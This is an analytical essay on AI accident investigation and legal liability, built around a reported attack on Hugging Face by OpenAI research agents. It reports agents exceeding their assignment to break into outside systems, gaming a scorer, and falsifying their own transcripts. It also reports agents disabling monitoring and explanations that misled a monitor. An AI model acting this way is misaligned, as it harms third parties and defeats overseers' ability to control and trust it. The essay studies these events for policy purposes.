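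A more serious difficulty is that no government appears to have set up an accident board for AI in general. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which studied major hacks, had no power to compel evidence. The case for an AI board therefore rests mostly on analogy with aviation, where investigators have decades of experience with similar machines. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents effectively will take deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide. Ortega leaves open whether his proposed agency would have the technical capacity to investigate.

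Aviation law also requires airliners to carry flight recorders, so that investigators have evidence to examine. AI law has no real counterpart. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe and Asia, and found that none fully specifies what a company must preserve when someone halts a dangerous system. The paper proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence they need to decide on a shutdown. Investigators would need much of the same evidence afterwards, and no subpoena could obtain it if the developer had never recorded it.

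## The case for voluntary inquiry, and whether liability makes companies less candid

The best argument for voluntary inquiry is that stronger legal powers could give investigators complete access to a company's records but make those records less informative. A subpoena can obtain only what the company has recorded, and employees decide what to record long before an investigator arrives. An engineer who expects colleagues to use her notes to repair a system has reason to write down everything that might have gone wrong, including guesses that make the company look bad. If she expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read her notes to a jury, she may write less or ask a lawyer first.

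A developer that investigates itself can also move quickly. Its staff know where the logs are and how to read them. They can show outside researchers an unreleased model or its training data under a confidentiality agreement, without first arguing about relevance and trade secrets. The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT copyright cases waited two years for an enforceable order to produce a sample of conversations. The researchers OpenAI invited to study the Hugging Face attack published their findings 36 days after the company admitted its role.

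### The review that OpenAI invited

OpenAI commissioned this work and set its limits. It asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only a limited period, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues describe the terms. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, the agents' instructions, what the agents did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' first message boards in May and most of their later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist did the work. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

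The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. On the first visit OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers could not tell how much this selection left out, so on the second visit they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

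It then invited the reviewers back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the board. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had posted them, and identified a likely author for six more.

OpenAI closed that gap about a week after the reviewers reported it, whereas a court could have taken months to resolve a dispute over it. The new material also changed the findings. The reviewers learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, in small ways, in roughly 7% of the cases. But the company had a choice throughout. On 3 August the reviewers had proposed either a broader set of data or a report that admitted its data were incomplete, and OpenAI had chosen the second. If it had stuck to that choice, the public would have read a report based on a minority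 of the evidence.

The larger set of transcripts let the reviewers reconstruct why the agents focused so much on the automated scorer. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. The reviewers searched for agents that had considered warning a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

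### What the reviewers could not check

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and told the reviewers that its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers therefore could not test whether the model would behave the same way in a similar situation.

The three reviewers also had far more text than they could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The assistants made mistakes that the reviewers missed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an obviously malicious act was malicious. The reviewers saw no sign that the assistants lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

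The agreement left out some of the most important questions. METR had published its idea of a full investigation on 28 July, the day before it accepted OpenAI's terms. According to The Decoder's summary, the part on root causes would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. The August review covered neither question, and it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the company's handling of the incident. It studied how the agents behaved and left questions about training, containment and management mostly to OpenAI.

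OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and cut some details about how the unreleased model was trained and used. In return, the reviewers could state at the top of the report whether the company had removed anything important without saying so, and they stated that it had not.

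More worryingly, Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the footnote shows that reviewers also have reasons to hold back, since one who embarrasses a developer may lose access to the next incident.

Readers made the same point in comments on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong. One argued that no other industry would call such a review independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another agreed that many questions remained but thought the report was much better than the company's account alone.

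### What OpenAI disclosed about itself

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, with the only detailed public account of how training may have shaped the model. Much of the account is unflattering. OpenAI's staff used AI tools to search the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of the computing environment, and sometimes earned reward for it. In another case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it, and training reinforced this. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents became much more common as training went on. OpenAI thinks this began with legitimate training in teamwork, which the agents then applied where nobody had asked for it.

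The hacking test made things worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios put these missed warnings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI published this material without a court order, even though it would be useful to a lawyer suing for negligence.

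OpenAI was less forthcoming about management. It did not explain why on-call staff let the June evaluation continue, and it said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Forlini notes that the report also omits the exact prompt the agents received, and OpenAI did not respond when she asked about it.

The two August reports also disagree about motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but the reviewers say the agents no longer needed them. Hiding the answers better would help if OpenAI is right, but if the reviewers are right, it would be more useful for developers to remove impossible tasks and tell the agents how scoring works.

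OpenAI also wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, yet the reviewers found falsified passages in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log. The reviewers could not have pursued the question, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. For the same reasons, they could not have checked OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

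### Other accounts that companies gave freely

Voluntary inquiry can find incidents that no outsider knows to ask about. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations while attempting hacking exercises. A regulator would have had to learn that something had happened before it could demand the records of those incidents.

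In September Anthropic published a further assessment, which by then covered four incidents, and changed its explanation. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, an automated monitor flagged 1% of Claude's actions when it could read Claude's reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Claude's explanations had apparently led the monitor to classify the actions as acceptable. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but the correction also shows that an honest first account can be wrong about the cause. Readers of the July version had little means of discovering the error themselves.

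Deeper access can come with heavier redaction. In November METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was advancing, for which Anthropic willingly provided about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. The study shows what a willing company can offer, though it was not an accident investigation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

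On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. An auditor already working with a company when something goes wrong could examine the records before anyone cleans up the machines. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that shut its auditor out would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. To find the root cause, the auditor would also need permission to examine model training as well as company policies, and to publish findings the company disliked.

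CrowdStrike, the security firm that later assisted OpenAI, gave a more complete account of its own failure. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It published a preliminary explanation within a week and a root-cause analysis on 6 August. Part of its software was written to take 21 inputs, but another part supplied only 20. Earlier updates had never used the twenty-first, so tests had not revealed the mismatch. When the new update used it, the program tried to read memory it should not have, and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike also acknowledged that it should have released such updates in stages, and it hired two outside firms to review its code.

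Shareholders had already sued CrowdStrike by then, and Delta Air Lines, which had cancelled thousands of flights, had hired a prominent trial lawyer, but CrowdStrike still explained the error. It had less to lose than it might seem, because every affected customer had the faulty file and independent engineers were already analyzing it. An AI developer can more easily leave things out, because its training records stay inside the company. CrowdStrike also wrote little about management in its analysis, explaining the missing safeguard but not why the company had gone without it for so long.

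### Why lawyers run the investigation

Two rules let an American company keep an investigation confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and can extend to an expert who helps the lawyer understand the facts. The work-product doctrine protects documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation, although an opponent can obtain factual material by showing a substantial need for it. Neither rule protects the facts themselves. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege covers what an employee tells the company's lawyer, but the employee may not refuse to disclose a fact he knows just because he also told it to the lawyer.

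Companies therefore have a reason to route technical work through lawyers, and courts must decide whether the lawyers' involvement is genuine. The best-known ruling concerns the bank Capital One. In 2019 a hacker obtained data on about 106 million of its customers and applicants. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for help with incidents. After the breach, its outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same services on the same terms, except that Mandiant would report to the lawyers. Capital One gave the finished report to its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. When customers sued, the bank claimed the report was work product.

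In May 2020 a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report, and the district judge upheld the order a month later. The bank had to show that it would not have commissioned a substantially similar report without the prospect of litigation, and it could not, because any bank would want to know how a hacker got in. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ordered the law firm Clark Hill to produce a similar report, partly because the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

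OpenAI could face the same argument over the work CrowdStrike did to assist OpenAI's lawyers. In an update of 29 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that outside advisers including CrowdStrike were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done. The technical report says the advisers also helped identify changes to technology and procedures. OpenAI would have needed this help even if nobody could sue. If it can't show that its lawyers needed the work to give legal advice, a judge who followed the Capital One ruling might order it to produce CrowdStrike's findings.

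These rulings make more evidence available in the current cases, but lawyers also learn from them what to avoid next time. A company that wants to keep its report confidential has reason to hire an investigator it has not worked with before, give the report to as few people as possible, and perhaps not ask for a written report at all.

### What investigators told Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. Interviewees described lawyers who told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted the investigators' direct contact with the client's engineers, and hired firms that did not know the client's network. Some lawyers told investigators not to write a final report. When there was a report,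 lawyers often kept it from the staff who could have used it to prevent another attack.

These interviews are the best direct evidence that fear of litigation reduces what companies write down. The interviewees had watched it happen, and the practices make sense as responses to the court decisions. Interviews can show how a practice works and why people follow it, but these cannot show how common it is, because the incidents they covered were not a random sample. Some investigators may also resent taking orders from lawyers, which could bias their accounts. The study has no comparison group of companies that faced the same attacks without any prospect of a lawsuit. Those companies might also have recorded little, to save money or avoid bad publicity.

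The effect on AI developers could be larger, because a company hacked by criminals is at least partly a victim, while a developer whose own agents attacked somebody else has more to fear from a full account. But a developer's systems automatically record much of what an agent does, and a lawyer who advises against a written report cannot easily stop that recording without making the company's own research harder. Lawyers have the most influence over the staff's messages and explanations, which investigators need to understand management decisions.

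Legal demands may also lead developers to invite fewer outside reviewers, if they expect a regulator to read the reviewers' drafts. The FTC's investigation now covers METR, whose researchers sent OpenAI a private version of their report that includes material missing from the public one. METR was not working for OpenAI's lawyers, so OpenAI would find it hard to claim privilege over that version. Developers may therefore insist on hiring reviewers through a law firm.

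### Evidence that disclosure can coexist with liability

Hospitals have faced the same fear for decades. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began to tell patients when its own investigation found that poor care had injured them, and to offer them an apology and compensation. It still defended care it considered reasonable, and patients kept the right to sue.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare the years before and after the programme was fully running.

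| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The hospital's average monthly liability costs, adjusted for the number of patients, also fell by about 59%. Admitting mistakes did not lead to the surge in lawsuits that many hospital lawyers would have predicted.

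But the study followed one health system with no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The system insured itself and employed its doctors, so it could admit fault without persuading an outside insurer. A 2018 study of Massachusetts hospitals by Kachalia and colleagues had comparison hospitals. It found that some measures improved at some of the participating hospitals, and that liability did not worsen at any of them. Neither study measured whether staff became more candid in their notes. Both show that a hospital can admit its errors and survive even though patients can still sue, which weakens the argument that liability makes honesty irrational. An AI developer might reason differently, because it could face one claim large enough to bankrupt it, while a hospital settles many claims of limited size.

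The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under this policy if the agency had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they reported. These are correlations, and inspectors may have paid more attention to companies with more to confess. Still, the result suggests that the threat of punishment can increase disclosure when a company gains by coming forward. However, the disclosures concerned breaches of written rules, which are easier for a company to recognise than the cause of an AI model's behaviour.

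In another example, OpenAI published its report while state officials were already demanding its records and outside lawyers were involved in its response, so legal risk did not stop it from publishing. The example doesn't show what the report would have contained without that risk. OpenAI might have said more about its managers, or it might have published less because nobody was pressing for an explanation.

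Whether liability makes a company less candid seems to depend a good deal on how the law treats a company that tells the truth. This would explain why the studies of hospitals and polluters appear to conflict with the interviews with breach investigators. The breach lawyers described by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods have good reason to expect that a written explanation will help their opponents and bring their client no benefit. But an admission led to quicker and cheaper settlements for hospitals in Michigan, and to a lower penalty for polluters.

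### Making candour less costly

Legislatures could change that treatment while leaving developers liable for harm, for example by separating factual findings from legal advice. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose keeping incident-response documents confidential whether or not a lawyer commissioned them, and in return requiring companies to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. An AI developer could then let engineers write freely without putting a lawyer in charge, but would have to disclose details such as the sequence of events, the state of the safeguards and the results of any attempt to reproduce the behaviour. A legislature would have to define that list carefully, because a company could put its most useful conclusions in whatever category remained confidential.

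Most federal courts also hold that a company that gives a privileged report to a regulator loses the privilege against everyone, including plaintiffs. The appeals court that covers California took that position in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). A statute could let developers give such reports to a safety agency without losing the privilege elsewhere. Officials would learn more, although victims would not benefit directly.

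Reduced penalties for self-reporting are another way to reward disclosure. Under the environmental policy, a company generally has to report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it. The agency can waive the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness, but may still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. For AI, a regulator could reduce penalties only if the developer preserves the logs and checkpoints and lets investigators examine them. Otherwise, a developer could qualify with a short, selective account. The reduction would not protect the developer from private lawsuits, which may be what its lawyers fear most.

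**Protected safety interviews** would help investigators learn what people know but haven't written down. The US Air Force promises witnesses in its safety investigations that it will use their statements only to prevent accidents, and it can run a separate inquiry to collect evidence for legal purposes. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a crash survivor wanted the safety investigators' report for his lawsuit against a propeller manufacturer. The appeals court let the Air Force withhold the confidential testimony but required it to release factual findings by mechanics who had examined the wreckage. An AI law could similarly protect what engineers say in interviews but require the release of factual findings from the logs. Prosecutors would lose some confessions, but they could still use any document or witness they found independently.

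Employees may also need protection from their employer. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers may not retaliate against them for reporting, to the authorities or internally, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, and must give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer on another team who noticed agents leaving notes for one another might not be covered, and might not know whether the notes were a sign of catastrophic risk. A law meant to reveal causes would protect anyone who reported in good faith that a company had concealed or misdescribed a safety incident, however small the harm.

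### Evidence that would settle the point

To learn whether liability reduces candour, researchers would need to compare similar companies under different legal rules. If one state created a new legal claim against AI developers and others did not, researchers could count incident reports before and after the change. Engineers who did not know where each report came from could judge how far it traced the cause. But the number of reports could rise because incidents became more common, and most large developers operate in every state, so a claim in one state could affect their conduct in the others. Researchers would also need to see internal documents, since a company could keep publishing reports while its staff wrote less in private.

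It would be more practical to compare voluntary accounts with records that companies later have to produce. Discovery in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, or the FTC's investigation, could reveal what managers knew in May and June 2026 and whether OpenAI's August report left out an important cause. Such an omission would show that the report was less candid than it seemed, but researchers would need evidence of why OpenAI left the cause out before they could blame liability. Drafts that included the cause until a lawyer removed it would be such evidence, though privilege might protect them.

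## Whether existing law was enough after the Hugging Face attack

State officials have investigated the Hugging Face attack under consumer-protection and nuisance laws that long predate AI agents. Alabama announced a subpoena 34 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and California sued the company 12 weeks after that. Officials could therefore open an inquiry without waiting for a legislature to create a new kind of liability. According to California, getting the records that would explain the attack was harder.

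### From disclosure to lawsuit

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim, but it chose to work with OpenAI instead of suing. The state attorneys general could act without its permission. In early August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), they directed the company to preserve everything "relating in any way" to the July intrusion, including any use of other accounts or services.

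The letter left OpenAI to decide what was related. A checkpoint from the spring would matter if training in those months had helped cause the attack, but nobody outside the company could yet tell whether it had. The letter also arrived about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so it could not protect anything the company had already wiped while cleaning up.

After Alabama signed the letter, its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on 24 August over what he called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI already faced a broader subpoena from 42 attorneys general, who had demanded documents about its business practices on 12 June, a month before the attack, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Lyn (2026), *OpenAI being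 investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. The documents they sought included material on deep learning models, company policies and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter its users, so consumer-protection officials were already asking about the models themselves before the attack.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. That month he also said that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena, probably on 30 September, though some later reports put it in October. His office wrote in its release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), that he had served it "yesterday", and Grande (2026), in *Calif. AG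 Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, dates the announcement to 1 October. The release described a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Federal officials were slower. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry, and the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Myrow notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that FTC investigations can take years. Florida's criminal inquiry into OpenAI concerns a shooting, and Arizona's concerns suspected intrusions into banks.

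Private groups have also gone to court. On 29 September a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court, arguing that the company knew its agents were out of control before the attack (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). In November a group of nonprofits that included Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Anthropic under the state's law on unfair business practices, seeking a court order to stop them from developing more advanced AI (Mint, *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*).

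Those nonprofits may struggle to reach discovery. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an association can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to deal with a threat to its mission. A judge would still have to accept that the nonprofits' spending counts as such a loss.

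California's attorney general, however, can ask for penalties and a court order under the same law without showing that anyone lost money, and he can sue to stop a public nuisance before it does serious damage. State officials can therefore bring a civil case over a near miss, even when the victim has decided not to sue and no private plaintiff could.

### California's case

Bonta filed his complaint on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

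The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the judge counts violations. If each of some 80 incidents were one violation, the two named companies would owe about $400,000 in total. But California courts can count misleading statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. This gives the state's lawyers a financial reason to focus on what OpenAI told the public.

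The nuisance claim addresses the cause of the attack more directly. The state argues that unsafe development, training and testing allowed agents into other people's systems, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing this way. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. If the judge follows that case, the state will need to prove what OpenAI's managers knew, which gives it good grounds for demanding their messages. Because the claim mentions training, the state can also argue that training records are relevant.

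California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta's office has called the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", which may overstate the admission. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported losses of control and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The total might include agents that left a test environment but did no damage.

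*California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the state's allegations that agents interfered with the software library RubyGems, a German website called DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, and took data from Australian government websites. The state also says that agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and the state says some of those agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Much of this was not new, because the state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures.

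Lawyers for California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes the passage from a CyberScoop report. If the description is complete, California had received no internal messages, agent logs or training records. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has also not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents. NPR reports that OpenAI is also accused of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

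OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow reports Pusateri as saying that the company has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He also told reporters that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected, and strengthened its safeguards. To Pusateri, the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

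OpenAI's last point has some support, because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. On obstruction, both sides could be telling the truth, since a company can brief officials repeatedly and still hand over few of its internal records. Investigators can use those records to check what company staff chose to explain in the briefings. OpenAI may also have intended to produce more later, since companies often answer a large subpoena in stages and California sued less than seven weeks after serving this one. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when IBTimes UK described the case.

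### What the inquiries added about the cause

The preservation letter and Alabama's subpoena may have protected or produced evidence, but the officials' announcements gave the public almost no new information about why the attack happened. California's inquiry produced one new fact of some importance, the count of more than 80 losses of control. OpenAI gave that figure to the attorney general's office, but it is unclear whether it did so in a briefing or in answer to the subpoena.

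The number of cases affects what investigators should look for. If the Hugging Face attack had been the only escape, a single badly configured test might have explained it. A long series of escapes suggests a fault common to many tests, such as in the network settings, the monitoring or the training of the models. Investigators could compare the incidents to see which models, tasks and test environments came up most often. They would need the logs for this, because they could not tell from the total alone whether the 80 cases had one cause or several.

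The public learned much more from OpenAI's own statements, even while the states were investigating. In mid-September the company published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to favour openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, NPR reported. The admission is valuable evidence about management because it suggests that some staff had identified a gap in the safeguards, though it doesn't show who decided to leave the gap open, or why.

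Pressure from the states may have encouraged these disclosures, but OpenAI also faced pressure from customers, journalists and other companies that were finding traces of its agents. The reported allegations don't explain how training produced the behaviour. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) pointed out that, as late as November, OpenAI had not publicly identified the unreleased model that took part.

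### Did California need a lawsuit?

One argument that existing law was enough is that the states could investigate without proving that an AI agent had a guilty mind and without the cooperation of any injured company. General laws on deception and nuisance gave officials a reason to ask questions, and OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents suggests that the questions had some effect. On this view, Slabe's proposed offence or a special rule of strict liability for AI might be desirable for other reasons, but officials do not need either to start an investigation.

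However, the states were still relying on liability. An attorney general who investigates possible deception is asking whether a company has broken a law that carries penalties, and the suit is an ordinary civil claim. The episode is good evidence against the view that officials need AI-specific liability to open an inquiry. It is much weaker evidence on whether they could investigate with no liability at all, because no state accident board with its own powers was investigating alongside them.

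Those who think a subpoena is too weak can cite California's complaint, nearly four months after the attack became public, that OpenAI had given it blog posts and redacted messages. California has the strongest practical hold over OpenAI of any state. It then sued. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in such a case might generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow, who has covered several cases against Silicon Valley companies, agreed that lawsuits can reveal a company's inner workings, but only if the parties do not settle before trial.

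The evidence for this view is incomplete, because California had another way to press its demand. Its attorney general normally issues investigative subpoenas under sections 11180 to 11191 of the state's Government Code, which let him ask a superior court to enforce them. NPR, the Los Angeles Times and the Associated Press mention no such request in their reports on the suit. Unless the state made one, its complaint can show at most that OpenAI did not satisfy a subpoena that no judge had yet enforced.

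A lawsuit can also help make evidence public, which would be an advantage even if OpenAI had handed over everything. Section 11183 of the same code makes it a misdemeanour for an officer to reveal confidential business information from subpoenaed records, except in an internal report, in court or in a few other situations. Officials could therefore learn the cause of an accident but be unable to publish it. If they sue, they can present the evidence to a judge, and California courts need specific reasons to seal evidence that a party uses at trial. Documents that the parties only exchange before trial may stay private.

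The procedure in this case could also suit root-cause analysis better than that of most civil trials. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) that a judge, not a jury, decides government claims for penalties and court orders under the Unfair Competition Law. A jury usually gives its verdict without reasons, but a California judge who tries a case without a jury must, if a party asks, issue a written statement explaining the factual and legal basis for the decision on the main disputed issues. The statement could explain how the agents escaped and what managers knew, though only as far as the legal claims required.

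### How a company can resist a state subpoena

State courts generally apply a test as lenient as the one in *Morton Salt*, so a company that objects to a relevant demand is likely to lose eventually, but it may still benefit greatly from the delay. In April 2016 Massachusetts demanded records from ExxonMobil about what it knew of climate change. Exxon challenged the demand, the state's highest court upheld most of it two years later, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2019. An AI developer could replace its models several times in that period. The engineers who understood the old models might have left, and investigators might no longer have the software needed to run them.

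A state also needs legal authority over the company. California can easily show this because OpenAI has its headquarters there. Alabama might have to show that OpenAI's business with people in the state gives its courts jurisdiction, and it might then need a California court's help to reach records or witnesses in California. Consumer-protection statutes usually govern trade or commerce, and OpenAI could argue that an internal test of an unreleased model is neither. A state can respond that the company made public promises about its testing, but this would shift the inquiry back towards marketing.

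Investigating would be even harder for foreign officials. Myrow reports that the California complaint describes an OpenAI agent hacking into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Australian authorities can examine the portal's logs and summon witnesses within the country, but they would have the same difficulty obtaining records held in San Francisco as the French prosecutors investigating X.

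Companies and campaign groups sometimes argue that a subpoena violates the First Amendment by punishing them for what they have said. In 2023 Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, reported that the social network X was placing advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton began an investigation and demanded the group's records under the state's deceptive-practices law. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the demand because the group was likely to prove that Paxton had retaliated against it for its journalism.

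*First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin* concerned when a recipient can bring such a challenge. First Choice runs centres in New Jersey that counsel pregnant women against abortion. The state's attorney general suspected it of misleading patients and donors and issued a subpoena that covered the identities of many donors. Lower federal courts held that First Choice had sued too early, because it faced no penalty until a state court enforced the subpoena. In 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that First Choice could sue in federal court because the demand itself could injure the group by discouraging people from supporting it.

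These decisions let a recipient challenge a subpoena before the state tries to enforce it, but they would probably not help OpenAI much. Agent logs and network settings reveal nothing about donors or political allies. OpenAI would have to show that officials were punishing it for protected speech, when the obvious alternative explanation is that they were investigating because its agents broke into another company. Exxon similarly accused the attorneys general of Massachusetts and New York of retaliation, and a federal judge dismissed the claim as implausible in 2018. OpenAI might have a stronger case against a demand for its lobbying plans or its private discussions with critics of AI regulation.

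An outside reviewer would have a stronger case than OpenAI. If an attorney general disliked a report on a developer and then demanded the reviewer's drafts and list of funders, the reviewer could rely on both decisions. Courts might protect the independence of such groups this way, but doing so would also close off a source of evidence about the accident.

### Could Congress or the president stop the states?

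Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law that conflicts with it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. That would be difficult for general laws on nuisance and deception that do not single out AI. California Attorney General Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

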